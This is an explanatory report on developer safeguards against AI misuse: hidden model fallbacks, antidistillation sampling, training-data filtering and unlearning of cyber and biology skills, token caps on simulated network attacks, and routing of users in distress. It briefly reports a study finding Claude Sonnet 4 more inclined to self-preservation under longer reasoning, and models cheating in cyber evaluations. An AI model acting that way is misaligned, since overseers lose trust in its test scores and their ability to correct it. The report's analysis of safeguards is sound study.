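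The 0.03% estimate suggests that most tests would never have triggered the safeguard. But a test of how much a model can speed up AI research, which safety researchers particularly want to measure, might trigger it constantly. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators several versions of a model before release, which solves the problem for them. Researchers who tested the public version on their own would have underestimated the speedup.

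Several critics thought the policy had more to do with competition than with safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect says it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic replied that bans on using a model to build competitors are standard in the industry. That is a reasonable defence of refusing to help a rival, but not of charging the rival for help that is secretly worse.

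Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticized the safety argument because Anthropic said it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development yet kept using its best model for its own research. The restriction could therefore slow everyone except the leader, and would reduce risk only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it holds back. Howard proposed the reverse, that the laboratory with the top model should stop using it for frontier work while everyone else has access. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That would last only until another company used the top model to overtake the leader.

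### The reversal

Anthropic told reporters on 10 June that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. It said it would now handle flagged requests about frontier AI development in the same visible way as hacking and biology requests. On 11 June it revised the system card to match.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change while it refined the classifiers, a drawback that follows from the original case for secrecy. It gave no new estimate of the share of traffic affected, so the size of the increase is unclear. A user flagged by mistake can still deal with a visible switch to a good model much more easily than with a rare, invisible one.

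The visible fallback may not hinder a rival much. FrontierSWE, a test of 17 very long engineering problems that include machine-learning research, ranks models on each problem. Fable 5 had the best average rank, 2.12, followed by Opus 4.8 with 3.26 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 3.94. On that evidence, a rival whose requests Anthropic sends to Opus 4.8 loses Fable 5's lead but still has a model at least as good as the main alternative. As with hacking requests, refusing outright would hinder the rival only a little more.

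The revised card also keeps a note on how the hidden version might affect the model's welfare, about which Anthropic says it is very uncertain. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and instances of Mythos 5 showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs of distress. Anthropic also described the safeguards to Mythos 5 in interviews. The model raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some reservations.

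A trained model's stated preferences are weak evidence about its welfare. The reasoning failures matter regardless of one's view on model welfare, because they show that altering a model while it works can make it reason badly, not just leave out some expertise. A user who doesn't know about the alteration may mistake the result for an ordinary answer.

### Altering answers to hinder copying

Researchers have measured the downside for users of a related technique, which alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Copiers particularly value the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Developers can protect this reasoning by showing only a summary. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the reasoning in full but making it poor training material.

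A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chooses each according to a set of probabilities. Antidistillation sampling gives every candidate token a score:

score = log p / τ + λΔ

Here p is the probability the model would normally give the token, and τ controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a small stand-in for the copier's model. The model chooses each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. When λ is zero, the model writes normally. As λ rises, it increasingly favours tokens that would harm a copy trained on them, even if they are less natural.

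In tests on mathematics problems, a model using antidistillation sampling could still get 70% right when training on its answers left the copy worse than before. Adding ordinary randomness gave the same protection only once the original model's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling is clearly better than random noise, but it still lowers the original model's accuracy.

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) retested it against their own method, which trains the alteration into a small add-on beforehand. The table gives accuracy on school-level word problems at four strengths.

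| Strength | Sampling: original | Sampling: copy | Add-on: original | Add-on: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.7% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 55.5% |
| Second | 84.0% | 55.7% | 83.5% | 50.8% |
| Third | 78.9% | 50.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Strongest | 64.8% | 38.6% | 65.1% | 34.2% |

Moving from the mildest to the strongest setting of antidistillation sampling lowered the copy's accuracy by 22.4 percentage points and that of the original, which ordinary users rely on, by 24.9. The add-on protected better at each strength, but turning it up reduced users' accuracy by nearly the same amount. Sampling also increased the time for a batch of answers from 25.8 seconds to 89.2, compared with 31.5 for the add-on.

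Accuracy scores don't capture some of the damage. In one example from Savani and colleagues, the model responds to a question about a painter's sales with a string of unrelated words, claims it can't help with sales calculations, and then solves the problem correctly. Dao and colleagues call this pattern anti-distillation hacking. They checked 50 answers from each method and found fully valid reasoning in 31 with sampling and 36 with the add-on, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't check any unaltered answers, so the results don't show how many of the faults the alterations caused. A user who needs only the final figure may not mind these faults, but a student trying to learn the method needs the same text as someone trying to copy the model.

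Other researchers report a much smaller loss of quality. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite the reasoning, which reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 61.3% and improved the original's. The original improved because the second model, which was far larger, corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model would have no stronger one to do the rewriting. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) focuses on keeping the rewritten text informative for human readers, but Ma and colleagues found that its approach protects less.

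The protection also seems unlikely to last. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the copier's ability to detect altered text as part of the problem, and a rival might likewise have tested Fable 5 for hidden weakening. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found that milder alterations lost their effect once the copier trained the copy further. They think even a 10% relative loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a developer to impose on its users.

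Antidistillation methods are meant to keep answers useful to the reader, whereas Fable 5's safeguard was meant to make them less useful. But the safeguard affected only flagged requests, while a developer using antidistillation who can't tell copiers from customers would have to alter the reasoning for everyone. Dao and colleagues warn that this could reduce users' trust. A developer could limit that damage by telling all users that the displayed reasoning has been altered, as long as the final answers aren't weakened.

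## Keeping a skill out of the model: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and filtered training data

Fable 5's safeguards, hidden or visible, control a model that can do the dangerous work. A developer can also try to train a model that can't. If a model has the skill to write an exploit but refuses, anyone who gets past its safeguards can still use that skill. Rephrasing the request won't help an attacker if the model lacks the skill.

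GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. Better refusal training would have helped only to a point, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. If the model couldn't build exploits, they would first have to teach it how.

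### Three ways to make a model unable

A developer can act at different stages of training:

- Filtering removes dangerous material from the text used in pretraining, so the model never reads it.
- Omitting practice affects later training, in which models attempt tasks such as programming and training reinforces what works. The developer leaves hacking tasks out.
- Unlearning takes a finished model and trains it further, to remove one skill while keeping the rest.

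Filtering the training data leaves the least for an attacker to recover, but correcting a mistake in the filter can mean repeating the most expensive part of training. Unlearning takes little effort to try on an existing model. Omitting practice takes almost no effort, but a model trained on much of the public internet has still been exposed to a great deal of material about computer security.

### Opus 4.7: an experiment without a comparison

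Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing that it would limit access to the stronger Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic wrote that during training it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while leaving other skills alone. The Opus 4.7 announcement does not explain the method.

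The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, lists the cyber scores from the model's system card. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: puzzles solved | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Cyber ability thus barely changed from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while other abilities rose. Anthropic reports notable gains in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. One of the largest improvements outside programming, according to The Decoder, was a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about office documents. A selective reduction in cyber ability would produce this pattern.

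However, two of the three cyber tests could hardly have shown a change. Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly all of Cybench, and it almost never completed a Firefox exploit. If Anthropic ran its usual 250 Firefox trials, the scores amount to two exploits for Opus 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7. Partial exploits in the same test roughly doubled, from 22.8% to 45.2%, which is evidence against a strong selective effect. Scores can also fall without an announced reason. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6, a much larger fall than on CyberGym.

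The scores are therefore consistent with a small selective reduction but don't establish one. To measure any such reduction, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the experiment.

### Opus 5: no deliberate cyber training

Anthropic described a simpler policy for Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The system card adds that any cyber skill probably came from general improvement.

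That skill turned out to be considerable. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, all tested without safeguards. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages that depend on one another.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
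| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Omitting cyber training did not stop the skill from improving. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had this training, yet Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99. Sonnet 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber work, produced none. Among these models, hacking ability rose with general ability.

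Opus 5 may still be worse at hacking than you would expect from its general ability. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks, and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, another programming test. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so if hacking depended only on programming skill, Opus 5 should have nearly matched Mythos 5 at hacking too.

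It did so only at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 crashed 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 crashed 80%. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 completed an exploit in 60% of the attempts where it made any progress, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. (Opus 4.8's crash rate on OSS-Fuzz is uncertain. Anthropic's June card gives 61.5% and its July card 38.5%, and because these add up to exactly 100%, one card may have swapped successes and failures.)

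Opus 5 might trail Mythos 5 at exploitation because it lacks cyber training, but it might also be generally weaker at long, difficult work. It also trails Mythos 5 on long biology research tasks, where the missing cyber training is probably not the cause.

In its own tests on simulated company networks, the UK AI Security Institute judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get a long way without writing a sophisticated new exploit. The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has a foothold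 inside. The simulations had no active defenders, so a well-run network would be harder to attack.

Retrying also removes much of the protection. If attempts were independent, three tries with Opus 5 would produce a Firefox exploit about 89% of the time, slightly more often than one try with Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by a wide margin on almost every cyber test that Anthropic reported. But by September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all the cyber tests in Opus 5.5's card. If Anthropic left cyber training out of Opus 5.5 too, the omission delayed the skill by only a couple of months, but if Anthropic restored the training, the jump would be some evidence that leaving it out of Opus 5 had worked.

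### What a weaker skill allowed Anthropic to do

Because Opus 5 was weak at exploitation, Anthropic could set looser safeguards, which benefited honest users. Anthropic let anyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, and expected the model's cyber classifiers to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. A company could then use Opus 5 to check its own code without being sent to an older model.

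A missing skill also limits the damage when a classifier fails. Suppose that classifiers miss one attack in 20, and that each missed attack gets one attempt at a Firefox exploit:

chance of a working exploit = chance of getting past the classifier × chance that the model succeeds

The result is 4.4% for Mythos 5, 2.6% for Opus 5 and 0.4% for Opus 4.8. All three would be zero if refusals always held, but the skill gap matters because refusals sometimes fail. When Opus 5.5 regained the missing ability, Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin on its classifiers, and it is working to reduce the false positives.

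### Controlled experiments on filtered data

To isolate the effect of removing knowledge, researchers need models that differ only in what was removed. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained such a set for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a leading commercial model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

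The filter first searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms connected with dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two. A classifier then judged whether each flagged document contained hazardous knowledge, so that ordinary medical articles could stay in. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering increased the computation used for training by less than 1%.

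The table compares the unfiltered model with the one trained on data from the stricter filter. The two dangerous-knowledge tests use questions with four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strictly filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43% | 35% |
| Dangerous biology, without seeing the options | 36% | 24% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45% | 43% |
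| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% |

When the model could not see the options, its score fell to chance. It still beat chance on multiple choice, where general reasoning can help rule out wrong answers. Its general scores hardly changed, so the effect was clearly selective, which the Opus comparisons do not show.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as someone who downloaded an open-weight model might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. That many tokens would fill roughly 2,500 books. A skilled group could collect that much material and pay for the computing, but a novice probably could not. Anyone who can collect it already has much of what the filter removed.

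Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues report that filtering lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

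(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model had very little knowledge to begin with, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that could score 80% before filtering.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford directly tested the effect of model size in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a history of public health contains one medical paragraph, a document filter must keep or discard the whole text, while a token filter can stop the model from learning from that paragraph and keep the rest. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering and did less damage to other skills. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as poor at medical text as an unfiltered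 model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

The effect grew with model size in those experiments, which is encouraging. But leading models are much larger and learn more from each example, so the few dangerous passages that a filter misses could matter more. These models may also infer some missing facts from the remaining data.

### How long unlearning lasts

In a common form of unlearning, the developer trains a finished model so that dangerous text produces meaningless internal activations, while also training it to respond to other text as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied such a method to a model with seven billion parameters. The model's score fell from 64% to 31% on hazardous biology questions and from 44% to 28% on hazardous cybersecurity questions. Its general knowledge score fell by only one point.

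These scores look at least as good as those from filtering, but they don't last as well. Much of the knowledge usually stays in the model, and unlearning mainly blocks access to it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been there.

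Unlearning is therefore a weak safeguard for an open-weight model. It is more useful when the developer keeps the model's files private and users can only send requests, though a stolen copy would be as easy to retrain as a public one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one without picking up its hidden knowledge. This makes the removal much harder to reverse, but takes a large share of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

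### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model but leaves its ability to understand a difficult text. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a user pasted in a document or the model retrieved it with a search tool.

One reply is that the user must first find the right document, which is harder for a novice than for an expert who already has the papers. A model may also add little once users have the key source, as the virology problem in the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested. But that was a single problem, and a stronger model might explain the paper better.

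A developer that runs the model itself can also filter what its search tool returns, or remove the tool. Neither step blocks documents that the user supplies, and neither protects an open-weight model, which anyone can connect to a search engine. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends combining the filtering of training data with other safeguards. Training a filtered model to break down when it processes dangerous text protected better than filtering alone, though not against every attack.

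Documents supply facts more easily than practical skills. A model can read which protein matters, but a manual on exploits would not necessarily give Opus 4.8 the persistence and judgement that Mythos 5 shows over hundreds of steps.

### When dangerous and useful skills overlap

Filtering worked in biology partly because the dangerous knowledge was narrow. Few people need detailed facts about dangerous pathogens, and a model can discuss nutrition or heart disease well without them. The loss mostly affects specialists. In the unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues, general knowledge scores fell only slightly on average but sharply in virology and computer security, so a vaccine researcher or a network administrator would have found the model much worse.

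Hacking is far harder to separate from other skills. Finding flaws requires the same close reading of code as ordinary debugging, so removing that ability would make the model worse at writing secure software. Improving Opus 5's programming also made it better at hacking, even though no one trained it to hack.

The best reply is to target a later stage, the building of exploits. Finding and fixing flaws take almost entirely the same skills, but turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes additional skills that most programmers never use. Opus 5's scores were roughly what a defender would want. Targeting exploit-building still hinders some defensive work, since security teams sometimes build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix immediately.

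Anthropic can lift Opus 5's classifiers for verified security professionals, but that wouldn't give those teams a skill the model never learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way around this. During training, the method steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. The developer could in principle keep the complete version for vetted users and give everyone else the reduced one.

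The method worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabelled, in a test that removed knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Reversing the removal took seven times as many training steps as reversing a standard form of unlearning. But an encyclopedia's biology articles are much easier to label than the parts of programming that matter only to an attacker. If a skill develops from ordinary debugging, as Opus 5's apparently did, much of it would end up in the parameters that the developer keeps.

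## Limiting how long a model may think or work: simulated cyberattacks and users in distress

A developer can also leave a model's skills unchanged and limit how long the model may use them. A long attack on a company's network takes millions of tokens, so a token cap can stop it partway. But a model also needs tokens to work out whether a request is harmful, and a cap that cuts this reasoning short can make its answers less safe.

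### What a token budget pays for

Reasoning models write private reasoning before they answer, and each token of it counts towards the token budget. An agent also uses tokens whenever it acts, because it rereads its instructions and earlier results before choosing the next action. A token budget therefore restricts much more than a cap on answer length, which limits only the text the user sees.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set separate limits for thinking and for the whole task. Models could reason for up to 16,000 tokens each time the software called them, and the limit for the whole task ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. When the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on.

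These settings give a rough estimate of how many actions a token budget allows. If an agent rereads 65,000 tokens on average before each action, 10 million tokens are enough for about 150 actions and 100 million for about 1,500. If it also reasons for the full 16,000 tokens before every action, 10 million tokens are enough for only about 120, so under a fixed total, more reasoning leaves room for fewer actions.

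### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models, including Opus 5, on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside and has to copy sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It usually gives a model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each and counts the steps completed in each run.

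AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. By July, open-weight models were catching up, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
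| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. It also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, in three of ten runs.

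The ranges have no active defenders and do not penalise an agent for setting off an alarm. AISI also turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability without refusals. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

### What a cap would have prevented

AISI limits its runs to keep tests affordable and comparable, but its results also suggest what a developer's cap would do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens would therefore have prevented every complete attack AISI had seen by then.

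The cap would not have prevented the steps the agent took before it was stopped, though a refusal that held would have. Someone who takes over from the agent keeps the passwords and network map it collected, and a skilled intruder might finish the job by hand.

A cap is also much less effective against short tasks. AISI has a separate set of hacking tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as exploiting a website. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, only about 8% of these tasks needed a budget above 10 million tokens. If one task takes a skilled person twice as long as another, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for it, so a cap stops the longest projects first.

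Small changes to a cap make little difference. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on these exercises by about the same amount:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(budget)

Here a and b depend on the model and the tasks. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Halving a cap of 50 million tokens would lower this model's success rate only from 30% to about 25%.

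The same token cap restricts a more capable model more. Older models often got stuck long before their tokens ran out, so a cap would hardly have affected them. On The Last Ones, extra tokens eventually stopped helping Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, because it lacked the ability to go further. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

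Retrying is less of a problem here than it was with Opus 4.8's exploits. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens helped least on tasks where each action changes the environment for the next, such as programming. They did not make this comparison on the cyber ranges, but actions in a network attack also change the environment for later ones, and ten runs that each end at step 12 don't add up to a complete attack. But users can split work across sessions or accounts, so a cap on single runs protects only to the extent that the developer can link those sessions and accounts.

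### How long a cap lasts

A token limit that stops today's model may not stop the next one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress under a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, Mythos Preview solved all six exercises estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, within the same limit.

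The comparison exaggerates the pace somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. Six long tasks are also a small sample, and AISI has little data on how long people take to do them. A steadier estimate comes from the trend before Mythos Preview, when the length of tasks the best models could reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million extends the length of tasks the best models can complete from about 2 hours to 14. Cutting the budget by a factor of 20 therefore shortens those tasks by a factor of seven, or about 2.8 doublings. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, newer models limited to 2.5 million tokens would reach 14 hours in about 13 months. They would get there sooner if progress continued at the pace of April 2026.

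Competitors may undo it sooner. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can decide when it stops. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that, before Kimi K3, open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Cost is also not much of an obstacle, since a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

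The cap could prevent a complete attack for about a year if the attacker can use only the capped model, but it would have delayed an attacker willing to switch to an open-weight model by only a few months. Refusal would not have delayed that second attacker any longer, since Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Useful work that a cap would stop

How much a token cap harms honest users depends on their work. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved scores by only 0.3 points, so someone asking about a medicine would lose almost nothing under a strict cap. But on a set of research-level mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points.

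Programmers could accept a generous token cap but not a tight one. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. On one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. A cap of 16 million would therefore have made little difference to those programmers, and it is well below the number of tokens a complete attack on The Last Ones required.

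A cap would hurt larger projects much more. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch, making progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. A cap would also hinder security teams, because someone hired to test a company's network has to take the same long chain of steps as an intruder. A developer could limit the damage by applying the cap only after a safety classifier flags a task as hacking, but this would still affect security teams.

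### Sending users in distress to another model

OpenAI's first plan for people in distress was to give the model more time to think. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that conversations showing acute distress would go to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. It said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

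By late September, OpenAI was testing the system, which sent some messages from GPT-4o users to another model. Users reacted strongly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI soon changed the plan. On 3 October it released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, the fast model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that sensitive conversations would now go to Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, so that help would arrive faster.

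OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-5.1 that allows a comparison of the two approaches. The table gives the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards.

| Model | Delusions, psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Self-harm intent | Self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 25.1% | 68.8% | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
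| GPT-5 Instant, October | 94.4% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 95.0% |

In August, the reasoning model did better than the fast one in all four categories, which supports OpenAI's original plan. Retraining the fast model then improved responses on delusions and emotional reliance far more than switching to the reasoning model would have. A model trained on such conversations doesn't need to reason at length to avoid agreeing that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts.

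On self-harm intent, however, the October version of Instant failed 10.7% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 4.1%, so moving these conversations to the faster model may have made them less safe. The size of the gap is uncertain, because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a score of 93.3% for the October model in the same category, which is a failure rate of 6.7%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the fast and reasoning models may differ in their training. Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI says almost nothing about what the tests contain, and noted that GPT-5.1 Instant can start reasoning on its own before it answers.

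### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the October update reduced unwanted responses in real use by 65% for mental health emergencies, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance. A response counted as unwanted if it did not fully meet OpenAI's written standards. The figures compare the October model with the August version of Instant, so they measure the effect of retraining, not of longer thinking.

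Psychiatrists and psychologists also graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

On mental health, OpenAI's automatic grader recorded a much larger change, from 27% of answers meeting the standards to 92%. The baselines differ, but OpenAI also used the same standards to train and grade the model, so the smaller improvement the clinicians found is probably closer to what a user would notice. The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up, and all these figures come from the company.

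OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so false positives may well outnumber correct flags, as with Fable 5's classifiers. But a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer from a model trained to take more care, which is usually less of a loss than a weaker answer to a biology question. Refusing every flagged message would be much worse, because it would leave a person in crisis with no reply.

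In May 2026, OpenAI added short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports internal tests of the notes on deliberately hard cases, using GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. Safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, so the fast model can draw on careful reasoning without delaying the user's answer.

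### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

Longer reasoning helps most when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose a model must piece together from a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, though going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning. Low effort did worst on requests that required several linked deductions, and extra reasoning helped more on the harder requests.

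Most of that improvement seems to come from models recognising the harm. With more reasoning, they missed the harmful purpose less often, but cases where they warned the user and then helped anyway fell by less. More reasoning may therefore do little to stop a model that notices a problem and continues anyway.

Reasoning can also lead a model to excuse a harmful request. *SafeRBench* (2025) found a strong correlation between the safety of a model's reasoning and the safety of its answer. One large Qwen model often treated malicious goals as reasonable assumptions, and its answers were easier to act on. Longer responses were slightly safer on average, but the link was weak.

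The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which reports tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. Models overthought simple problems and were distracted by irrelevant patterns. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more inclined towards self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, and described this as a wish to keep helping users. The researchers designed the tasks to make accuracy decline, so the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy but don't measure how often it does.

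The self-preservation result is a poor argument for capping reasoning length. The paper suggests that longer reasoning may reveal preferences that short reasoning does not. If so, a cap would make the inclination harder to detect without removing it, and testers who used short reasoning budgets would miss it.

These results are fairly consistent with each other. Extra reasoning helps when a model has to connect scattered signs, such as signs of distress that emerge over many messages. It helps less when the right answer is obvious or training has already taught the model what to do.

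### Capping the work without capping the thinking

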